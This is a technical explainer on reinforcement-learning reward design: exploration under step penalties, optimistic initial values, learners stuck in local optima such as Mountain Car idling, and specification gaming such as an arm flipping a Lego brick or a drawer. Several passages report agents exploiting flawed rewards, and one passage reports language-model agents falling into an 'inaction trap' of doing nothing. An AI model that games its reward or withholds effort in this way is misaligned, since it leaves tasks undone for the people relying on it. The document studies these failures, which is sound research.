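Each extra state therefore slightly more than doubles the average number of moves needed to reach the goal. One state takes 2 moves, two take 6 and three take 14. The average for n states is 2^(n+1) − 2, which is 2,046 moves for ten states and about 2.1 million for twenty. Koenig's formula is 3 × 2^(n−2) − 2 because he counts the goal among the n states and allows only the forward move at the start. A chain with ten forward moves has n = 11 in his count and takes 1,534 moves on average.

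The first success teaches the agent only about the last state, where the forward move now has a Q-value of 1. In the next episode the agent must reach that state by chance again, and on the way it learns the right move in the state before it. The agent continues to learn the right move in one more state per episode, working back from the goal, and the nine further episodes take about 2,070 moves in total. Reaching the goal for the first time therefore takes about half of the learning time.

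### How a uniform penalty helps the search

Under the step penalty, the table changes from the first move. Suppose the agent starts by staying in the first state, which lowers the Q-value of staying to −1. Moving forward still has a Q-value of 0, so the agent does that next. In the second state it tries going back, and the Q-value of that action falls to −2. When it next reaches the second state, it goes forward, because that action is still at 0. The agent keeps choosing untried actions because the penalty lowers the Q-values of the ones it has tried.

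Even if the agent breaks every tie by going back, it reaches the goal of the ten-state chain on its 90th move (with a learning rate of 1 and no discounting). A random walker reaches the goal within 90 moves about one time in 25. The penalty doesn't indicate where the goal is, since forward and backward moves incur the same penalty. It helps because it makes the Q-values record the search. The record is imperfect, and the agent goes back from the fifth state twice, the second time because the way forward has come to look equally long.

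This works because all moves cost the same. A cost on effort, which an agent can avoid by standing still, may discourage exploration instead.

### How general the gap is

Whitehead (1991) proved a lower bound on the expected learning time of Q-learning when its values start at zero and the only reward is at the goal. The bound applies to environments where a single move can undo any action and no state is more than k moves from the goal. Except at the outer edge, all states must also have the same number of actions that lead closer to the goal, the same number that lead further away and the same number that leave the distance unchanged. If more than half of the actions that change the distance lead away from the goal, the expected learning time grows exponentially with k, and the base is the ratio of actions that lead away to actions that lead closer. If 55 per cent lead away, the ratio is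 1.22, and increasing k by ten multiplies the bound by about seven.

Whitehead expected bad moves to outnumber good ones in many real tasks. For example, a robot that fits engine parts together at random will do something useless or harmful far more often than something helpful. His theorem does not cover the reset chain, because an agent sent back from the eighth state cannot return there in one move. Koenig proved the exponential growth for that chain separately.

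*Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) shows that, with a step penalty, Q-learning with all values starting at zero reaches the goal in at most on the order of n³ moves in any layout, where n is the number of states including the goal. The bound holds if actions have fixed effects, the agent always knows which state it is in, and every state can be reached from every other. No algorithm that has to try an action to learn its effect can improve on n³ in the worst case. The paper describes a layout in which any such algorithm can need (n³ − n)/6 moves, which is 165 for ten states and 1,330 for twenty. An agent that also builds a map is never slower than Q-learning and can be much faster in some layouts.

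Koenig's thesis gives a sharper bound for particular environments. Up to a constant factor, it is the total number of actions across all states times the longest distance to the goal. For the chain with ten states before the goal, that product is 20 × 10 = 200.

Earlier researchers had concluded that an agent without prior knowledge needs either exponential time or an extra exploration mechanism to reach the goal. Koenig and Simmons (1996) showed in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that the agent needs neither if each action is penalised or the Q-values start higher. Their bounds cover only the time until the agent first reaches the goal, and learning the whole route takes longer.

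The layout matters as much as the reward. If the wrong action moves the agent back one state instead of to the start, a random walker crosses the ten states in 110 moves on average, and the goal reward is fairly usable. Koenig found that environments with reversible moves, such as grid worlds and sliding-tile puzzles, are easy even for search methods that fail elsewhere, and warned that this makes them poor tests. A designer who tries the goal reward in a small grid may therefore see no problem with it.

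### The penalty as a high starting value

The penalty and the higher starting values turn out to be the same remedy. Give every state in the chain the potential 1/(1 − γ), give the goal the potential 0, and multiply the goal reward by γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the potential is 10 and the goal reward becomes 9. The potential-based bonus from the previous section, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then gives:

- for an ordinary move, 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1;
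- for the move into the goal, 9 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −1.

This is exactly the step penalty, so the step penalty is a rescaled goal reward plus potential-based shaping.

By Wiewiora's equivalence, an unshaped learner whose Q-values start higher by the potential makes the same updates. To see why, write the Q-value as its starting value plus all changes so far. For the shaped learner, the size of an update depends on

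reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × (best next Q-value) − (current Q-value).

The other learner receives no bonus, but its Q-value is higher by Φ(s′) at the next state and by Φ(s) at the current one. These differences add the same γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its update. If both learners' Q-values have changed by the same amount so far, this update also changes them by the same amount.

A learner whose Q-values start at zero under the step penalty therefore behaves like one whose Q-values start at 10 and that receives 9 at the goal. Dividing everything by 9 gives a goal reward of 1 and a starting value of 1.11, or 1/γ in general. Koenig derived the same starting value differently, by matching the two learners' Q-values update by update. He also showed that a starting value of 1 works, with the advantage that it doesn't depend on γ.

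No action in the chain has a true value above 1 under the goal reward, so an initial value of 1.11 is optimistic, meaning too high, for every action. An ordinary move from one untouched state to another lowers its entry to 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, while untried moves keep their 1.11. The agent therefore favors moves it hasn't tried.

### When the starting value is too low

*Reward function and initial values*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, gives the general rule. If every ordinary move earns r, an agent that never reaches the goal collects a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). Early updates pull the Q-values towards this number. If the Q-values start above it, the values of tried actions fall and the agent explores systematically. If they start equal to it, the agent moves at random. If they start below it, the values of tried actions rise and the agent keeps repeating those actions.

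A third reward for the chain gives 0.05 for each ordinary move and 1 for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.9, staying in the chain forever is worth 0.5, while arriving after T moves is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^(T−1), so the shortest route is still the best.

| Ordinary move | Last move | Value of never arriving | Ten-state chain, Q-values starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −10 | Explores; 90 moves with every tie resolved badly |
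| 0 | 1 | 0 | Wanders; 2,046 moves on average |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | Loops forever in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 |

Under the third reward, the first time the agent goes back from a state, the Q-value of that move rises above zero. The untried forward move stays at zero, so the agent goes back every time it reaches that state again. It reaches the goal only if its first ten choices all happen to be right. Unlike the bicycle agent, this one earns less by looping than it would by reaching the goal. Occasional random moves would eventually get it out of the loop.

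Matignon and colleagues tested the rule with a simulated mouse in a 20 × 20 maze, where each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.6. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the threshold is zero. In the first trials, the mouse reached the goal sooner with starting values above zero than with starting values of zero. After some trials, it took more steps per trial with the higher values because it was still drawn to unexplored corners, and this effect grew as the starting values increased. They gave no results for starting values below zero because the mouse took too long to find the goal.

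### Where the equivalence stops

Wiewiora's proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and two learners with the same experiences. It also assumes that the agent's choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, which is true of most common rules for choosing actions. Turning the reward of 9 into a reward of 1 shrinks those differences. This doesn't change the choices of an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, but an agent that chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exponentials of their Q-values becomes more random unless the designer rescales its randomness setting too.

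Wiewiora left the case of continuous states open. In such problems, the designer usually replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, whose weights each affect the Q-values of many states. When training lowers the estimate for a tried move, it may also lower the estimates for untried moves, so the Q-values show less clearly which moves the agent has tried. Even adding a constant to all potentials can change how a network learns.

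The two rewards can still lead to different results when the agent uses a neural network. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, trained deep Q-networks on Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a valley. They extended the valley to the left, which made the exit much harder to find, and returned the car to its start at random times during training. With a reward of 1 at the goal, moderate resetting helped the agent find the goal more often and learn faster, based on 2,048 runs per setting. With a penalty of 1 per step, the learning curves with and without resetting largely overlapped.

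Zhou and colleagues conclude that finding the goal was the main bottleneck under the goal reward but not under the penalty. In the ordinary, shallower valley, the car reliably found the exit, and resetting didn't help under either reward. This fits Koenig's point about layouts, although the experiment compares resetting rates and doesn't isolate optimism as the cause.

They found a second effect in a grid world with tabular Q-learning. Resetting cut off long detours, so the episodes that reached the goal were shorter and carried its value closer to the start. Finding the goal and propagating its value back are separate tasks, as in the chain, where each took about half of the time.

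### Policy gradients gain nothing from the penalty

A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and has no table of Q-values that can be set high at the start. In the ten-state chain, an agent that moves forward with probability 0.50 in each state has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going straight to the goal. Raising that probability to 0.51 in one state increases the chance by about 0.00002. With twenty states the increase is about 0.00000002, so the untrained agent is on a plateau, where small changes to its policy barely change its expected return.

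*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a version of this for a chain of H + 2 states with γ = H/(H + 1). At policies far from optimal, the gradient can be exponentially small in H, and so can the higher derivatives, up to an order of about H/log H. The curvature of the return is therefore little more help than its slope in finding a better policy. An algorithm that starts at such a policy and stops when the gradient is close to zero would return the policy unchanged.

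The result concerns exact gradients, which an agent could compute only if it knew the environment perfectly. A real agent estimates them from episodes, and its estimate under the goal reward is zero until an episode reaches the goal.

The step penalty barely helps here. Its expected return is the goal-reward return times γ/(1 − γ), minus a constant. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the exact gradient points in the same direction and is longer by that factor. With γ = H/(H + 1) the factor is H, so in a chain with H = 20 the penalty makes the gradient 20 times larger, but the goal-reward gradient shrinks exponentially as H grows. The penalty barely helps with sampled gradients either if the method compares each episode's return with the average, as many do. Episodes of equal length that all miss the goal earn the same return, so comparing them gives no direction for the update.

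So the advantage of the step penalty depends on starting the Q-values at zero. Policy-gradient methods need other help with exploration. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a chain to show how these methods get stuck when episodes don't start from a wide enough range of states. If a policy always heads away from the goal and never gets near it, changing its action in a single state doesn't increase its reward. If some episodes start one move from the goal, the agent can learn that move first and then work backwards.

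Another remedy is to reward exploration directly. *MADE* (2021) compares four methods on the same kind of chain: a plain policy gradient, two versions with a bonus for keeping the policy random, and one with a bonus for visiting less-explored parts of the environment. The version with the exploration bonus quickly reached an optimal policy and outperformed the two with randomness bonuses. Like the step penalty in Q-learning, the exploration bonus steers the agent away from states it has already explored.

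### Predicting learning time from the reward

Several researchers have looked for a number that can be calculated from a reward function to predict how fast an agent will learn. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the reward horizon, the delay between taking an action and being able to estimate its value accurately. Good shaping should shorten this delay, and the ideal bonus, much like a potential set to the optimal values, reduces it to a single step. In experiments with a grid world and a simulated two-legged walker, Laud found that agents learned faster when the horizon was shorter.

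However, the reward horizon doesn't explain why Q-learning finds the goal far sooner under the step penalty than under the goal reward in the chain. Under the step penalty, forward and backward moves both earn −1, so the agent still has to reach the goal to learn their true values, and that delay is as long as it is under the goal reward.

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) studied two other measures. The action gap is the difference between the best and second-best Q-values in a state. The subjective discount is the lowest discount factor at which the reward still makes the intended policy optimal, so a low value means the agent needs little foresight. They first generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava square. About 5,000 made the intended policy optimal, but the speed of Q-learning varied widely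 among them. A low subjective discount was a reliable, though imperfect, sign of fast learning.

Sowerby and colleagues then compared rewards on a chain of 60 states in which the agent moves one state left or right. With γ = 0.95, the action gap was 0.0024 under the goal reward and 0.0485 under the step penalty, and Q-learning was much faster under the penalty. But the larger gap can't be the whole reason. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 would give it about the same gap as the penalty, yet a learner whose value estimates start at zero would still wander at random until its first success. They keep all rewards between −1 and 1, which rules out this change. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the gap from that of optimistic starting values.

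Their results for subgoals are harder to explain by optimism alone. They marked every third state as a subgoal. Giving all 19 subgoals the same reward of −0.7, against −1 for ordinary states, made learning slower than having no subgoals. Rewards that rose towards the goal made it faster. A reward with a different value in every state also did well when they designed it for a low subjective discount, but one with an action gap near zero did much worse. *Tiered Reward* (2022) also uses rising rewards, sorting states into tiers from worst to best. It reports faster learning than under a step penalty in several small environments, and more tiers could speed it up further.

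In 2022 Abhishek Gupta and colleagues proved that a learner given a rough guess of each state's value can avoid exploring states that are clearly not worth visiting, if the guess is accurate to within a known factor. This would save time in a maze with many side passages, but not in a chain, which has none.

In 2023 Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan proposed the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of moves an agent must look ahead to find the best action if it judges the positions it reaches by playing on at random. In 155 environments from common benchmarks, it predicted the performance of two standard deep-learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, better than earlier bounds. In the reset chain, random play rarely reaches the goal, and under either reward, all attempts of equal length that miss it earn the same return. The effective horizon is therefore long under both rewards.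 This fits the behavior of a policy-gradient method but doesn't account for the head start that the step penalty gives to Q-learning when its values start at zero.

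## Mountain Car with a cost on effort

A penalty on effort is zero when the agent does nothing, unlike the step penalty in the chain. In continuous Mountain Car, many learners end up doing nothing, although reaching the goal would earn far more reward.

The car has to reach the top of the hill on the right of its valley. At each step the agent chooses a force between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). In the current definition, the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, full force changes the car's velocity by 0.0015 per step, while gravity on the steepest part of the slope changes it by 0.0025. The car therefore needs a run-up from the left slope.

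### What each behaviour earns

Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. Every step gives a penalty of 0.1 × a², where a is the force. The episode stops after 999 steps if the car hasn't reached the goal. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) still uses the same reward.

| Behaviour | Return without discounting |
|---|---|
| Full force at every step, never arrives | −99.9 |
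| Random force between −1 and 1, never arrives | −33.3 on average |
| Random force between −0.5 and 0.5, never arrives | −8.3 on average |
| Engine off | 0 |
| Arrives after 100 steps at full force | 90 |

The second row follows from the average of a², which is 1/3 when every force between −1 and 1 is equally likely. A car that uses its run-up well reaches the goal in fewer than 100 steps, so a good solution scores above 90.

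Without discounting, reaching the goal always gives a higher return than standing still, because the penalty for 999 steps at full force is 99.9 and the reward for reaching the goal is 100. With γ = 0.99, a car that always uses full force has to arrive within 239 steps for its return to be above 0, but a good solution takes less than half that many. The optimal policy is therefore the intended one, and a car that stands still is stuck on a suboptimal policy.

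A learner that has never reached the goal has data only from the first four rows, where less effort means a higher return. Raising the goal reward to a million would change only the last row, so it wouldn't help this learner.

### How training brings the car to a halt

In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) call this reward deceptive. They tested it with DDPG, an algorithm that trains two neural networks: a critic, which estimates Q-values, and an actor, which outputs one action for each state. Training shifts the actor's action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

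Suppose the actor has learned to leave the engine off. A single push of force a costs 0.1a² and earns nothing, because the car rolls back into the valley. Unless the car already has nearly enough speed to reach the top, the Q-value is therefore

Q(s, a) = −0.1a².

The slope of this curve is −0.2a, which is negative when the actor starts to push right and positive when it starts to push left. Training reduces the push in both cases, so standing still is a local optimum.

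Colas and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of each method. DDPG reached the goal within 50,000 steps in only 22 per cent of trials with random noise added to its actions, and in 42 per cent with noise added to the actor's weights instead. A method that tries out varied policies without using the reward reached the goal after about 3,800 steps on average, while its policies were still essentially random. The task is therefore easy to explore, but its reward makes it hard for DDPG.

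### When the reward comes too late

An actor can stay stuck even after the agent has found the reward. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, studied this in a task so simple that failure is surprising. A point starts at position 0 on a line and moves up to 0.1 left or right per step. Moving to the left of 0 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other moves give a reward of 0, so effort is not penalized.

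They ran DDPG 10,000 times with different random seeds. With its usual noise, it succeeded in 94 per cent of runs. Because that noise starts each episode near zero, they then tried a fully random action on one step in ten. About 1 per cent of runs still failed after 100,000 steps, although the agent kept reaching the reward through random moves.

Success depended on how soon the first reward came. Every run succeeded when it came within 50 steps, 96 per cent succeeded when it came later, and 87 per cent succeeded when it took more than 1,600 steps.

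The failures start when training pushes the actor to an extreme, which happens quickly even without any reward. In about half of the runs, the actor ends up going right everywhere. The critic then learns the value of each action if the actor goes right from then on, which is 1 for an action that crosses 0 immediately and 0 for every other action. The critic's estimates are flat around the action the actor chooses, so they give the actor no gradient to follow. As long as the actor doesn't change, these estimates are correct and don't change either.

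More data doesn't solve this problem. The stuck runs didn't recover even when Matheron and colleagues let the optimal policy collect the data after 20,000 steps. Most runs that drift right do escape, however, because a neural network usually smooths the jump from 0 to 1 into a slope that leads the actor back.

The situation is worse in Mountain Car. The critic's value estimate curves down on both sides of the idle actor's action instead of staying flat, so training undoes small departures from standing still.

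Two changes raised the success rate on the line to 100 per cent. One was to sample 100 actions, pick the one with the highest Q-value and move the actor towards it. This becomes impractical when actions have many dimensions. The other was to use SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm whose policy stays partly random. Sampling helps only once the critic has learned from a reward. Before the first success in Mountain Car, the sampled force with the highest Q-value is the one closest to zero.

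### Ending the episode to escape the penalties

Similar local optima appear in larger simulations. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) presents 31 tasks. In some, a simulated robot must move forward as fast as possible, with penalties for large forces and falls. Duan and colleagues report that early in training, when a robot can't yet get far without falling, the local optima include "staying at the origin or diving forward slowly". Robots trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, tended to jump forward and fall over instead of learning to walk steadily. On the Walker task, REINFORCE had an average return of 507 over training, against 1,383 for a method that limits how far each update changes the policy.

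An agent can also stop the penalties by ending the episode. Irpan's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* describes a coworker's attempt to train an agent to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Penalties inside the room were frequent and positive rewards were hard to get, so the agent learned to leave quickly. Irpan notes that the story is secondhand and that he has seen no video of it.

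It is unclear from the anecdote whether the optimal policy had changed. Suppose reaching the target earns 100 and each attempt incurs 20 in penalties. A skilled agent earns 80, while a beginner that succeeds once in a hundred attempts averages −19. Leaving at once earns 0, so the beginner does better by leaving even though the optimal policy is still to reach the target. If even an expert's penalties exceeded the reward, leaving would be optimal.

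*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traces such behaviour to the value of an ended episode. When an episode ends, the agent in effect enters an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves and where every reward is 0. That state is the best place to be if all other rewards are negative and the worst if they are all positive, in which case the agent does better to put off finishing.

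They studied this in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A discriminator network estimates the probability D that a given move came from the expert, and the agent's reward is computed from D. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it encourages the agent to survive, while another, log D, is never positive, so it encourages the agent to end the episode early.

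In their example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the moves in each route, so a perfect discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The final move makes up half of the expert's route but a quarter of the imitator's, so it gets D = 2/3. The expert never steps back, so that move gets D = 0. Under the first formula, with logarithms to base 10, the rewards are 0.30, 0.48 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06, so the expert's route is no longer optimal, much as in the example of the circling bicycle.

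The sign of the reward can even partly substitute for demonstrations. When the discriminator output 0.5 for every input, a simulated one-legged robot received the same positive reward at every step. It reached about a third of the expert's score without any expert data, because staying up earned it more reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix the bias by giving the absorbing state its own reward. With a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth −100 and leaving is worth 0. If the absorbing state also gives −1 per step, leaving is worth −100 too, so the agent gains nothing by it. In their method, the discriminator learns this reward from how the expert's episodes end. On tasks in which a robot arm had to reach or push blocks, the agent using the survival-favouring formula failed completely without this correction, despite 600 demonstrations. With the correction, it learned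 quickly.

The method marks every ending with the same flag and sets the rest of the state to zero, so reaching the goal and falling over are represented identically. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that this can hinder learning when only some endings are successes. It also found that a version of the method needed more data than the imitation algorithm it was meant to correct. With a hand-written reward, the designer can set a different reward for each ending but has to anticipate them all. A careless rule for final states can also cause failures, such as the deaths in lava discussed later.

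### Adding the penalty after the task

For a car that learns to stand still, an obvious remedy is to leave out the cost of effort until the agent can do the task. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested this on simulated robots with the reward

(1 − w) × task terms + w × behaviour terms,

where the behaviour terms penalize things like effort and jerky movement. Training starts with w = 0. Once progress on the task levels off, w rises to its final value over 200,000 steps.

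On four robot-arm tasks with a final w of 0.25, the success rate was 97.6 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent for agents trained on the full reward from the start. For a mobile robot, the rate rose from 52.4 to 65.8 per cent. These are averages over only three seeds per setting. The timing of the switch mattered little as long as the first phase was long enough.

With w = 0.75, both methods had success rates near zero on the arm tasks. Doing little may have become the best policy at that weight. If so, the agent would be right to learn to stop in the second phase. Phasing in a penalty can help a stuck learner, but it doesn't change which policy is optimal under the full penalty.

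The method also requires the designer to sort the reward into task and behaviour terms. Freitag and colleagues store both parts of the reward with each experience so they can recalculate old rewards, which restricts the method to algorithms that learn from old data. During the first phase, nothing discourages violent movements, which could damage a real robot.

Removing the cost in Mountain Car would leave only the goal reward. The car would no longer learn to stand still, but it would have no reward to guide it until it reached the goal. The task terms in Freitag and colleagues' method can include shaping rewards, which guide the agent during the first phase.

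Other evidence on adding cost terms in stages is mixed. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried it for trucks on a highway, and Freitag and colleagues report that it was largely ineffective. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) trains a controller for electric vehicles in five phases and keeps the energy penalty at zero until the last, so the vehicle learns to follow its path first. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that abrupt reward changes can disrupt the critic or leave the policy optimised for an intermediate objective. It advises measuring performance on the final task throughout training.

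Language models that act as agents can stop acting for the same reason. Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap in *RLVP*. Their training method compares several attempts at the same task. If all of them fail, as in the chain, the only learning signal comes from penalties for forbidden actions, and the easiest way to avoid those is to do nothing. When they trained with penalties but no outcome reward, which makes doing nothing actually optimal, success fell to zero on every seed.

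Li and Shi keep the outcome reward and, without postponing the penalty, apply it to specific bad actions instead of a lack of progress. They also give credit for the correct alternative and start with a few demonstrations of it. On a set of command-line tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode, while productive ones rose from about 4 to 13. The model completed only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalties, so the result is weak evidence about more capable agents. The designers also had to identify the bad actions by hand.

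### Paying the agent to explore

An exploration bonus can offset the penalty on effort. Suppose the car receives a bonus of 1/√n in a state it has visited n times. Full force carries a penalty of 0.1 per step, so the bonus offsets it until the car has visited the state 100 times, and by then the car may well have found the goal.

A bonus that doesn't fade can change the optimal policy. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends bonuses that shrink to zero once the agent has learned how its environment works. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) rewards the agent for information about the environment and outperformed its baselines on many benchmarks. Estimating that information requires training several extra models of the environment, which adds computation.

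Colas and colleagues instead explored first, without regard to reward, and then trained DDPG on the collected data. In Mountain Car, this was only slightly better than ordinary DDPG and worse than exploration alone. On a larger task with a simulated runner, the best policies scored about 6,100 with the combination, 5,400 with DDPG and 2,100 with exploration alone. The designer has to choose which features of behaviour to vary during exploration, which for the car were its range of positions, highest position and energy use.

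Novelty isn't always informative, either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an agent that can either inspect something or keep a display active. Inspection produces at most two new observations, but the display keeps producing different labels, so a bonus based on visit counts gives more total reward for keeping the display on if the run is long enough.

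## The flipped Lego block and the upside-down cheetah

A designer can split a long task into stages and reward each one, instead of rewarding exploration in general. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) did this in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a blue one. While they were developing the reward, the arm learned to flip the red brick over instead of picking it up.

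### What each stage earns

The arm has six joints and three fingers, and the agent sets the speed of all nine every 50 milliseconds. An episode lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The agent learns with an extended version of DDPG, the algorithm that often left the car motionless in its valley.

In the finished reward, the arm earns an amount at every step that depends on the furthest stage it has reached:

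| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers around the red brick | 0.125 |
| Red brick more than 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Red brick stacked on the blue one | 1 |

Popov and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 cm because the brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it. But a draft of the reward measured height from the wrong point on the brick, which Irpan identifies as the bottom face. Turning the brick over raises that face, so the arm could earn the grasping reward without holding the brick. Any height above the threshold earned the same reward. If the reward had grown with height, the arm would have earned more by putting the red brick upside down on the blue one than by flipping it on the table.

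To compare the returns, suppose the arm needs 20 steps to flip the brick and 30 to lift it. With 0.25 for grasping and 1 for stacking, an episode without discounting earns:

| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Flips the brick at step 20 and leaves it | 32.5 |
| Lifts it at step 30 and holds it | 30 |
| Lifts it at step 30, stacks it at step 120 | 52.5 |
| Lifts it at step 30, stacks it at step 50 | 105 |

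Flipping the brick yields a return of at most 37.5, even if the arm does it immediately, and a stack that stands for 38 steps yields more. Popov and colleagues treat an average return above 100 as a sign that a policy stacks robustly. Heavy discounting could make flipping more rewarding than stacking, but if stacking takes 40 steps longer, γ would have to be below about 0.97.

These values are from the finished reward, and the paper doesn't give the values for the draft that led the arm to flip the brick. If the draft had similar proportions, stacking was still the best policy and the arm was stuck on a worse one. The boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, scored more by circling than by finishing.

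The stage rewards favour stacking only because the episode continues after the bricks are stacked and the arm keeps earning 1 per step, more than at any other stage. If stacking earned 1 only once and ended the episode, an arm that had lifted the brick at step 30 would do best to hold it until the last moment, collecting about 30 for holding it and 1 for stacking it. The stage rewards aren't potential-based, because the arm earns the 0.25 again at every step.

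### A wrong reward that also trapped the learner

Krakovna and colleagues attribute the flip to a misspecified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. They write that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

They are right about the grasping stage. If the task were only to lift the brick, flipping would earn as much reward per step as lifting, and probably sooner. In the full stacking task, flipping looks more like a local optimum. It is easy to find and earns reward at every step, while stacking earns four times as much but takes a long series of quite different movements. Both readings can be true, because a mistake in the reward for one stage can create a local optimum that a correct reward wouldn't have had.

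Krakovna and colleagues' first condition would also matter for the final stage. The published test for a stack checks the position of the red brick's centre relative to the blue brick, but not which way up the red brick is. Depending on the tolerance, the test might accept a brick balanced upside down.

Correcting the height measurement didn't by itself make the task learnable. Popov and colleagues trained ten agents under each of four rewards, starting every episode with both bricks on the table:

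| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Stacking only | No success |
| Grasping and stacking | Learns to grasp, very slowly |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Learns to grasp much sooner, but gets no further |
| All three, plus terms for distance | Learns to stack |

A quick, lasting stack earns far more than holding the brick under all four, yet only the last reward trained agents to do it.

One obstacle was that, on the way down to the blue brick, the arm stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward, so it learned not to stack. Suppose it has 60 steps left. Holding the brick for all of them earns 15. An attempt to stack takes 5 steps without reward, then earns 55 if it succeeds and nothing if the arm drops the brick and never recovers it. The attempt has a higher expected reward than holding only if it succeeds more than 27 per cent of the time, and early in training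 the arm succeeds less often than that. In another failure, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip that was unsuitable for stacking.

The distance terms have the form 1 − tanh²(w × distance), where w is a constant. Each equals 1 at zero distance and falls smoothly towards 0 as the distance grows. One such term rewards moving the fingers towards the red brick. The other raises the reward for holding the brick from 0.25 to as much as 0.5 as the brick approaches its place on the blue one. In the example, holding it there for 60 steps would earn up to 30, so an attempt would have to succeed 55 per cent of the time to be worthwhile. The term makes a clumsy attempt less attractive, but it presumably helps because the agent learns to bring the brick to a place where a small random movement can complete the stack.

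### Starting closer to the goal

Popov and colleagues also changed where episodes begin. This is safer than adding a bonus, because it doesn't change the reward or the best action in each state.

In one experiment, some episodes started with the red brick already in the gripper. Agents rewarded only for stacking still learned nothing, but some that were also rewarded for grasping now learned the full task. In another experiment, a trained controller moved the arm for a random number of steps before the learner took over, so episodes started at points all along the way to a finished stack. With the stacking reward alone, every agent then learned a robust policy within a million steps, which 16 robots could collect in less than an hour. Agents trained from ordinary starts with the full staged reward needed up to ten times as many steps.

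The drawback is that the trained controller must already be able to do at least part of the task, or a person must demonstrate it. In 1,000 trials from random starts, the learned policies lifted the brick 99.2 per cent of the time, stacked a brick already in the gripper 98.2 per cent of the time and completed the whole task 95.5 per cent of the time.

The learning algorithm also mattered. With the brick already in the gripper, ordinary DDPG, which updates its networks once per step, made no apparent progress towards stacking in a million steps. With 40 updates per step, the first agents succeeded after about 200,000 steps.

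Starting near the goal helps here for the same reason as in the chain of states. *Position* (2026) applies the idea to the version of Mountain Car with three discrete actions. During the first two million steps of training, some episodes start at a random point near the goal. PPO, a policy-gradient method, then solves the task. Training continues for another two million steps from ordinary starts.

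In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues generate the starting states automatically, without a demonstrator. Their simulator starts the gripper away from the object, at the object, holding it in mid-air, or touching it when it is already close to its final position. PPO trains on a mixture of all four. The reward is the same for every task and combines a success bonus, distance terms, and penalties for jerky movements and unsafe states. Although nobody schedules the starting states by difficulty, the agent learns to succeed first from near the goal and later from further away.

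In simulation, the trained policies inserted a peg in 95 per cent of trials, screwed in a table leg in 94 per cent and fitted a drawer in 90 per cent. Competing methods, which had 100 successful demonstrations to learn from, made some progress when the object always started in nearly the same place but struggled when its position varied widely. The mixture of starts worked only with enough simulations running in parallel. With fewer, agents learned to finish the task from near the goal but not to do all of it.

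Success rates also fell when Yin and colleagues trained policies that work from camera images and ran them on a real robot. The robot succeeded 85 per cent of the time with the peg, 56 per cent with the leg and 15 per cent with the drawer. The method requires a simulator that can place objects anywhere, and it only works for tasks that consist of moving one rigid object to a goal.

The drawer task shows a disadvantage of rewarding stages. The trained robot repeatedly flips the drawer over and then pushes it into the cabinet, without ever gripping it firmly. This counts as a success because the drawer ends up where it should. A bonus for grasping would have rewarded a stage that this solution skips.

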